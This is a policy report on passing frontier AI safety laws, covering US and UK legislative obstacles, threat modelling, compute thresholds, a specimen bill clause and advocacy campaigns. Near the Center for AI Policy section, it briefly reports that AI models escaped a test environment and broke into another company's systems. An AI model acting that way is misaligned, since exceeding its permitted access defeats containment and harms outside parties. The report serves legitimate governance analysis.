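The Senate may have more time in 2027, because a Democratic majority is likely to consider few of Trump's nominees. But committee chairs plan extensive investigations, and both parties have to agree on government funding and the debt limit. National Law Review also expects attention to shift quickly to the 2028 presidential election. If so, a major AI bill probably has to make most of its progress in 2027.

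There is less evidence on staffing. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members technical advice, and a typical personal office has few people to cover every subject. This probably makes it harder for members to judge a proposed safety test or computing threshold. But they still introduce AI bills, so a shortage of drafters is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

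### Rival committees

House committees divide policy by subject, and a bill that covers several subjects may go to several committees. Each chair can then delay it or demand changes. The genetic discrimination bill went through three House committees in 2007.

AI is especially likely to draw competing proposals from different committees. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one bill that would give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary and another that would give shutdown powers to the Homeland Security Secretary. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, each have their own AI framework. The tax committees also want to reconsider tax breaks for data centres.

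One solution would be a single committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, declined to rule out a select panel in October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some future committee chairs then lobbied against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

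This shows that chairs want to keep control of AI policy, but not that a dispute between committees has stopped any particular AI bill. The veto and the filibuster look like bigger obstacles for now.

### Is AI a partisan issue?

Voters are mostly not divided on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. National Law Review cites another October survey, in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation.

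These polls show what people favour, but not how much they care or which rules they want. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI and data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills gave the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI.

Members of Congress also work together on AI across party lines. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored a bill to make chatbots check users' ages. In November 2026 a group of House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democratic chairs and one Republican. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a federal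 permitting bill that would also protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres.

The clearer divisions are inside the parties. Some Democrats want a federal technical agency to set standards, others want AI companies to hold a charter like a bank's, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, wants to ban superintelligence. Among Republicans, the administration has resisted binding safety rules, but Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would impose some. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was making changes to the bill in November, including one on preemption, and might go ahead without him.

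Congress has held too few recorded votes on frontier AI safety to show whether the parties are divided on AI. Saunders points out that party leaders avoid scheduling votes on issues that would split their own members, so such issues may hardly appear in the voting record.

AI policy could still become more partisan. Philip Wallach, a scholar of Congress, told Stevenson that he expects Democrats to pass some popular bills knowing that Trump will veto them, to show voters what they would do after 2028. If one of these is a frontier safety bill, Republicans who might have supported it will come under pressure to oppose it.

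### Britain and Europe

Veto players don't fully explain why legislatures are slow to pass AI laws. Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary for a change in policy, and argues that policy changes less as the number of veto players grows. He counts only one in a Westminster system like Britain's, where a single party normally controls both the government and the Commons, but Britain still has no AI law.

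Labour won a large majority in July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, it promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but no bill to do this followed. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, much of Parliament's attention went instead to a data bill, which the two Houses repeatedly sent back to each other over AI and copyright.

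The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. According to a briefing on Mondaq, the government instead planned legal powers to let companies test AI products under supervision, and AI measures in bills on other subjects, such as health. By the autumn Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to develop a global code on AI, but he did not revive the bill.

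Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A technology lawyer replied that he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban on training.

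The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, more than three years after the original promise. The government could introduce a bill sooner, since it isn't limited to what the speech contains. The main obstacle is that ministers don't want one, and because the government is the single veto player, almost nobody can pass a law without its support. An outside group in London therefore mainly has to persuade the government, whereas one in Washington has to build a coalition of dozens of legislators from both parties. A change of prime minister or minister can undo the London group's work.

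Even after a law passes, its duties can be delayed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and many of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people from 2 December 2026, so legislators moved faster against a harm that already had victims, as they did in the United States.

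## How is a predicted harm turned into a protocol and a bill?

A drafter who wants a law passed before there are any victims has to describe the harm in enough detail for a legislator to see where a rule would stop it. "AI could make cyberattacks worse" is too vague. The drafter has to specify the attacker, the target, the steps of the attack and what the AI system adds at each step. Security engineers call this threat modelling.

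Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a hospital's computers. A developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The group gets hold of the model, either as an ordinary customer or by stealing its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The model finds a flaw in the hospital's software and writes a program to exploit it. The group breaks in and locks the records, and the hospital has to turn patients away. The first step, training such a model, has already happened. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls its cyber capabilities unprecedented.

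### Anticipating the harm

Threat modelling describes how a harm could happen but not how likely it is, and it covers only the routes somebody has thought of. Incident records help with both problems. Past attacks on hospitals show which steps slowed the criminals down, and so where a capable model would help them most. But officials can only collect records once they agree on what to count. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives this example in a close reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026.

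For harms with no record, drafters can use scenarios, which are short stories about a plausible future. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare policies for reducing three harms from AI in the media. Members of the public read the stories and suggested remedies. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways. A language model then rewrote each story as if a set of remedies were in force, and a model tuned to the public's ratings scored how much less severe the harm looked. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and their estimates agreed only moderately. The method measures perceived harm reduction, so it can help a drafter shorten a long list of options but can't show that any of them would work.

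Drafters can also consult experts through the Delphi method, which uses repeated anonymous questionnaires, usually to bring a panel towards agreement. A Policy Delphi maps disagreements and options instead. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, December 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance. Of the 203 experts invited in April 2024, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, including 12 who answered both. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

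The panel wanted stronger governance of AI than it expected to get. Most members (86%) wanted robust global governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Almost half wanted severe safety restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years, but only 9% expected them. No one thought it desirable for AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, but 81% thought it probably would.

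Ojanen and colleagues also asked experts what would keep the EU's AI Act from going out of date. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first, with 84% rating it important, followed by the power to amend the rules through secondary legislation, at 78%. A technology-neutral definition of AI got 61%. These percentages come from about twenty people, so one person changes them by roughly five points. Only one in seven of the invited experts took part, and they did not see the first round's full results when reconsidering their answers in the second. Still, a drafter could reasonably conclude that extra time is better spent on the enforcement section than on the definition of AI.

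### Placing the duty and writing the protocol

Each step in the hospital attack suggests a different duty. The developer could test the model for hacking ability before release, protect its weights, check its customers' identities or watch for suspicious use. The hospital could patch its software faster. Criminal law already applies to the attackers, but they may live abroad, and a prosecution comes after the attack has closed the hospital.

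Customer checks do nothing if the group steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A test before release covers both ordinary customers and open publication, and the developer also learns from it which weights need the most protection. There are also few companies to supervise. But a test can miss an ability. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, wants to pair testing with reports of harm after release, so a sensible draft requires both.

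The drafter then has to define the harm in words a court can apply. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The model must also contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. An attack on one hospital might fall short of both thresholds. A drafter worried about hospitals would need lower thresholds or a definition based on the target.

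A protocol for this harm could have the developer give the model a set of realistic hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off, to find out what it can do. The developer would then repeat the tasks with the safeguards on, to find out what a customer could get from it. If the second result was above a set level, the developer would improve the safeguards and test again before release. The developer would file the results with a regulator.

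Much of this already has a precedent that drafters can copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with international rules and finds four recurring measures, including a written safety framework that the developer regularly updates. Khan considers publishing safety reports the quickest duty to enact, because companies already write them. But she lists details that a drafter still has to supply, such as what each report must contain, how often it is due, where the company files it and who settles disputes about redactions. If the law leaves these details out, the company decides them. OpenAI's framework also makes evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability depend on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

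### Choosing the trigger

Legislators rarely want to impose such a protocol on every software company, so the bill needs criteria for which systems or developers it covers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September, applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, the law that followed the Bommasani report, imposes its main duties only on developers that use a very large amount of computing and have more than $500m in annual revenue (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, included a test score among its criteria.

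| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The developer knows before training whether the duty applies | Better methods produce the same ability with less computing |
| Revenue | More than $500m a year | Spares small firms and is easy to check | Misses a well-funded start-up with few sales |
| Capability | 80% on a listed test | Closest to the harm | Needs a reliable test, and a developer may not know the score until late in training |
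| Outcome | A death after a loss of control | Needs no forecast | Someone has already been hurt |

In the hospital example, the best trigger in principle is the model's hacking ability. In practice, a drafter would probably use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test result to decide what the developer must do next. A revenue condition protects small firms, but a small firm can also train a dangerous model.

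Outcomes are suitable triggers for reporting duties, as long as the drafter doesn't wait for the worst one. In the copy of California's definitions on Counsel Stack, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The New York State Senate used the same wording in the RAISE Act. If criminals stole a model that was good at hacking, the theft would not meet that part of the definition before they used the model, which is when a warning would be most useful. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists theft without requiring death or injury.

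### Verifiers, enforcers and stop orders

Someone other than the developer has to check the tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives this job to the Department of Energy, while the FRONTIER Act uses licensed private auditors. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The government would first have to acquire staff and access to models that it lacks. Drafters should specify what the verifier checks. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework could approve a company whose framework was bad. In the hospital case, the auditor should repeat the hacking tasks.

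Enforcement sections are easy to neglect. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that a single line among the bill's definitions creates the official who must write all its regulations. Small differences in wording can also turn a minimum penalty into a maximum one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1m a day. A December 2024 Senate bill sponsored by Mitt Romney capped the civil fine at $1m a day, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*.

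Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company may not deploy a covered system unless it takes part in the testing programme and hands over what the department asks for, which can include code and weights. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company could legally release a model even if the department found that the model could shut down hospitals. The department would write a report with recommendations, and Congress would have to decide whether to do more.

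A bill that requires approval must specify what happens if the reviewer is late. Romney's bill allowed 90 days for review, with a presumption of approval, and OpenAI's framework would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. With that default, a dangerous model could be released because the agency lacked the staff to review it in time. If the law instead forbids release until the agency decides, a staff shortage delays safe models too.

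Emergency powers apply to models already in use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the power to halt deployment but questioned leaving the first decision about release to the labs. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argues for writing emergency powers into law in advance because officials without clear authority may hesitate, or may overreact and nationalise the whole industry.

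### How a fixed trigger ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that took *C* operations when the law passed takes *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. Suppose the law's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the amount a model needed to become dangerous at hacking when the law passed, and *r* is 3. After three years, the same ability takes 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, operations. A company could then build an equally dangerous model with about 4% of the computing that triggers the law.

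Nobody knows how fast the computing needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which it halved every 8.4 months, equivalent to falling by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. This estimate is meant to include improvements made after the initial training, which most studies leave out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing so far.

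| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.7 times | Study of 231 models | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | Illustration above | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | MIRI | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The higher figures are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reaches a median of about 10 by comparing models directly, but individual results range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The rate may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for very small training runs. If the rate is lower for small models, the formula overestimates how quickly a dangerous ability will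 reach a hobbyist's computer.

Even so, MIRI's approach is the most relevant to a drafter. A threshold fails as soon as one developer trains a dangerous model below it, so the most efficient developer matters more than the average one. That developer may have saved computing by training on a stronger model's output (distillation), but this doesn't make the hospital any safer. A threefold efficiency gain each year is a cautious assumption, and a drafter should plan for faster gains.

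A trigger based on spending goes out of date even faster, because chips also improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. Combined with a threefold annual efficiency gain, this means the cost of training a model to a given ability falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year, so training that costs $1bn today would cost about $11m in three years.

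Fixed thresholds can also end up covering too many models. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. By then, a limit of 10²⁶ operations could cover many models far from the frontier and still miss a model that has today's most dangerous abilities but took less computing to train.

### Keeping the rule up to date

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of a covered system, but the definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The bill provides no faster procedure for that resolution, so the resolution would face the same obstacles as any other bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill itself shows how long this can take, as Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on it since the Senate sent it to committee the day it was introduced. Material from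 Sen. Blackburn's office describes a broader draft that would create the same testing programme.

Delegating the decision to an agency is quicker but carries the risk of capture that Dickinson raised. Khan warns that an agency which updates its own standards is always open to capture. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons, which limits the risk but takes months. Drafters can also restrict the agency too much. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt harmless models but could not extend the law to a cheap, dangerous one.

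Scheduled review requires little beyond staff time, but legislators can ignore it. The Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, including proposals for dealing with more efficient training. On future changes to the law, a bill on the Illinois General Assembly site goes no further than a finding that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

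A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a decision, but it also lets opponents end the law by blocking renewal. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would by then take about 4.6 × 10²², so the sunset comes much too late to repair the trigger. Critics of early regulation also use time limits. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposes a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

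A drafter could also write the decline into the act, so that the threshold falls by a fixed proportion each year unless the agency sets another figure. The proportion will be wrong, but less wrong than a fixed threshold, and the agency can correct it. A condition based on company size would stop the falling threshold from covering every university laboratory. No schedule will work forever, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that computing limits would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

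### The Responsible AI Act

The Center for AI Policy tried to settle all these questions in one piece of model legislation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the 2024 version section by section in *RTFB*. That version would have created a new federal agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers. Developers of systems trained with less than 10²⁴ operations would generally have had no duties. Above that threshold, developers would have had to register their training plans and test their systems every month. If a system scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, its developer would have had to stop training until it had a permit.

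The most closely regulated developers would have needed separate permits for their hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deployment. Panels of three officials would have scored each application within 60 days, partly on the applicant's reputation. Mowshowitz supported the design but thought this scoring gave officials too much room to favour companies they liked. He also thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low and that the yearly review of thresholds seemed designed only to tighten them. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the scheme an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning that the government would censor speech in advance.

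According to Mowshowitz, a developer that trained a system after officials had refused a permit would commit a felony, but one that used or improved a frontier system without ever applying would commit only a misdemeanour. This flaw could make the penalty backfire, because a developer that expected a refusal would be better off not applying.

In April 2025, the group published a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. Green-Lowe describes it as more "Republican-friendly" because it relies more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. The bill exempts developers that spend less than $1bn on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). An independent auditor must confirm that the safeguards are adequate before a developer can get a deployment permit. A federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards or refuse the permit.

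This changes who does most of the checking, but the government still makes the final decision. Both versions include a federal licence for software, so a Republican who objected to such licences would have the same objection to each. The spending exemption is probably the bigger concession, and it would soon be outdated. On the figures above, a developer could match a $1bn model for about $11m after three years and have no obligations under the act.

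The rest of the bill supports the permit system. If several companies contribute to a catastrophe, a court can make any of them pay for all the damage, so a large developer can't avoid paying by blaming a small business partner. The federal government can sue on the public's behalf, but private groups can sue only if they have lost at least $1bn. A single hospital with $200m in losses would therefore have to rely on the government or on existing law.

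Wholesalers have to report when they sell 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centres have to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe justifies this by saying that the government has no list of data centres and could not enforce a pause if it wanted one. The emergency powers are the broadest part. In the 2024 text, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress, seize model weights and order a general moratorium. The group's summary of the 2025 version includes compensation for innocent parties.

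Few members would introduce all this at once, and the group offered on its *Model Legislation* page to help offices write a compromise or extract a single part. That is a good reason to draft sections that work separately. The chip-reporting duty could stand alone, but the permit system is useless without the auditors and the office that reviews their work.

### A specimen clause

The following clause is an invented example for the hospital case, and its figures are illustrative. A full bill would also need sections to fund CAISI and license the auditors.

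*Testing AI models for serious cyberattack assistance*

1. "Serious cyberattack assistance" means help that is not otherwise publicly available and that would substantially increase a person's ability to disrupt a hospital or a supply of power or water.
2. This section covers a model if the developer spent more than $500 million on AI development in the previous 36 months and used more operations than the computing threshold to train and modify the model. It also covers any other model once CAISI has tested it, found it at least as capable of serious cyberattack assistance as a covered model, and notified the developer.
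3. Before releasing a covered model, the developer must test it by the method that CAISI publishes and give a licensed independent verification organisation the access it needs to repeat the test.
4. The developer must not release the model until that organisation certifies to CAISI that the safeguards prevent serious cyberattack assistance. If the organisation has not decided within 60 days, CAISI must decide within a further 30.
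5. If a released model presents an imminent risk of serious cyberattack assistance, the Secretary of Commerce may order the developer, with written reasons, to suspend access for up to 45 days. Only a court may extend the order.
6. The developer must tell CAISI within 72 hours of discovering that someone has stolen a covered model's weights or used the model to attack a service listed in subsection 1, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
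7. The Attorney General may seek a civil penalty of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.
8. The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations in the first year and falls by two-thirds each year. After public comment, CAISI may raise or lower the threshold or the spending figure in subsection 2, and must publish its reasons.

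## How do independent groups reach legislators?

An outside group that has drafted a bill needs a legislator to introduce it. In Congress, the group usually has to convince an aide first, because members rely on their staff to sort through proposals and recommend which to support.

The Center for AI Policy estimated how much time those aides have for each AI proposal. Suppose a staffer works 3,000 hours a year and divides them equally among six policy areas, including technology. If AI is one of 20 technology topics, it gets 25 hours a year. If 25 AI proposals share those hours, each gets one hour, which the Center thought interruptions would cut to 20 or 30 minutes. The inputs are guesses, and staff don't divide their time evenly, since a bill close to a vote gets far more. But the estimate shows why an independent group can't expect staff to find and read its research unprompted.

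*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an advocate's account of meetings in 2023, ranks the chief of staff as the most important aide, followed by the legislative director. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, points out that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because an office would rather humour a group than offend it. What staff do after a meeting is a better sign of interest than the meeting itself. Some staff sent the advocate legislation that their offices were drafting, and a few arranged introductions to members of Congress.

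British groups can more often meet the politicians themselves. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the UK Parliament, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that an MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, only 14 of them to staff alone (*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*).

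### What each method is for

In a private meeting, staff can ask basic questions and a group can learn what an office cares about. The Center for AI Policy tried to meet with most aides responsible for AI for half an hour every quarter. It also held briefings, mainly to find aides it didn't yet know, where a panel of experts spoke to many staff at once. The Center chose subjects that staff already followed, such as AI in music or education, and the more serious risks came up along the way.

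Demonstrations help reach people who have only seen AI do trivial things. One British staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate some of AI's risks to staff. Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the exhibits.

Commenting on a draft is the most direct way to change a bill, but an office will only share a draft with a group it trusts. Endorsements help after the bill is public. Most offices want to support bills that have a chance of passing, so staff often ask what other groups think of a proposal. They can learn the views of many groups from one coalition letter. Green-Lowe's staff also talked to people who disagreed with them, including some in industry and the open-source movement, so that they could tell an office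 who was likely to object.

Testimony puts an argument on the public record and lets legislators question it in front of their colleagues. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), says the group's briefings led to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, where he and a colleague testified.

Visits and messages from constituents show a politician that voters care. Congressional offices asked the Center for AI Policy which part of the public it represented, so it recruited student groups at 25 colleges. ControlAI built an online tool that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used to send over 160,000 messages. Messages alone seem to persuade few politicians. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which won the support of an estimated five to ten politicians. The emails may also have made it easier to get meetings.

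### The Center for AI Policy, 2023–25

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It began hiring professionals that winter and averaged about six full-time staff over its life. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and published 14 research papers. Its two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

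Three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to their draft bills, roughly one for every 135 meetings. The edits included giving a safety office more power and keeping its officials financially independent. Green-Lowe did not name the congressional offices because that would break Washington's norms. As a result, outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

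The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe worries that when nobody endorses such a bill, Congress concludes that experts don't think the risk is important.

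The group may also have influenced Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican it endorsed after he pledged to promote AI safety. He later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and parts of his letter resembled the group's questionnaire for candidates. He may have read the questionnaire, but he might have written the letter anyway.

Green-Lowe wanted congressional staff to know the group's model bill and trust its drafters before a crisis came, though he did not expect Congress to pass the bill soon. He thought advocates had wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from AI researchers and executives alarmed Congress but the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer. Another opportunity may have come in July 2026, when the group no longer existed. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into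 another company's systems, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*

It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but the next year its funding fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, and in May 2025 it had about $150,000 left. Eight funders it approached, including Open Philanthropy, one of the largest in AI safety, gave nothing.

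People familiar with the funders mostly blame the group's own mistakes. It hired too quickly, so some people ended up in jobs that didn't suit them and the team lacked technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early.

The other explanation is that funders are cautious about advocacy. A failed research project usually only wastes money, but a clumsy lobbying campaign can turn an issue partisan or produce a bad law that Congress never repeals. Some funders also feared that a weak group would take up staff time that might have gone to a better one. Tax rules also prevent many foundations from giving to 501(c)(4) organisations. By one rough estimate, less than 3% of spending on AI safety goes to direct advocacy.

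Both explanations are probably partly right. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, supported this group and other advocates, so funders did not reject lobbying altogether. But the group raised money easily in 2024, after much of its original team had left, which suggests that funders' attitudes changed too. Green-Lowe says none of the funders who refused gave him a specific criticism of the group's work. Almost all the evidence comes from former staff, who have an interest in how people see the closure.

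### ControlAI's briefing campaign

ControlAI built its British campaign around asking politicians to sign a public statement. Its staff started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, writing to politicians and offering each a briefing of about 45 minutes. Signatories note that leading AI scientists and executives consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised.

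By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 politicians, and one in three had signed the statement. By early 2026 it had over 110 supporters, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the supporters. By March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, and it had done most of this work with fewer than 15 staff.

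Two debates in the House of Lords followed, one on an international moratorium. In March 2026 Alex Sobel proposed the group's "kill switch" amendment in the Commons, backed by 11 MPs from several parties. It would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it, but allowed them to challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the government later rejected the idea.

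García Martínez has published unusually detailed advice based on these meetings. She first looked for politicians with an interest in AI, but found that approaching everyone worked better. Repeated follow-ups annoyed nobody, and some people thanked her for them. At the end of a meeting, she asks which colleagues might be interested.

One campaigner opens by showing politicians the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the names of the Nobel laureates and company heads who signed it. If she simply asserted that AI could cause extinction, they would reasonably ask why a campaigner should know. If a politician suspects the executives of hyping their products, she points out that the scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks. She avoids jargon and offers short phrases, such as that AI is "grown, not built", because politicians have to explain their position to other people.

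Politicians are usually polite, so she treats a signature or an introduction as better evidence of support than praise. She also learned to propose a next step early. One parliamentarian interrupted her to say that he could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.

Early on, staffers and MPs told the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and García Martínez sometimes believed them. Had the group followed this advice, it would have dropped its message. She now asks how many people gave a piece of advice, and wants much more evidence before changing a central message than a minor one.

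She says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. Numbers then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which support grew faster as colleagues recruited each other. She also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexual deepfakes. The acceleration does not seem to have lasted. The campaign passed 100 supporters around December 2025, reached 125 by early May 2026 and had "more than 125" at the end of July, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* The group may have collected signatures less actively while it worked on its bill to ban superintelligence.

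Its results elsewhere are more recent. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. In the United States, staff equivalent to just over one full-time employee met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices in a similar period. Although the group prefers to brief politicians themselves, it had to rely largely on their aides there.

### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

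In May 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's British campaign with eight others, chosen because they were well known, fairly successful and varied in method and size. They estimated each campaign's number of supporters, time taken and staff, and judged how much it asked of people and how new the issue was. They concluded that ControlAI's campaign, with about three staff working on the UK Parliament, was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics.

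Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. The group commented on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism, but also use the comparison to recommend giving ControlAI more money.

The conclusion depends heavily on who counts as a supporter. Of the 125 people who had signed by early May, 32 sat in devolved legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs. The table compares only the recruitment of MPs, using the paper's figures. It leaves out four campaigns that either recruited councillors or voters or have no clear count of MPs.

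| Campaign | What it asked MPs to do | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign the statement on AI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Accept broad principles | 130 at its peak | 180 | 0.7 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

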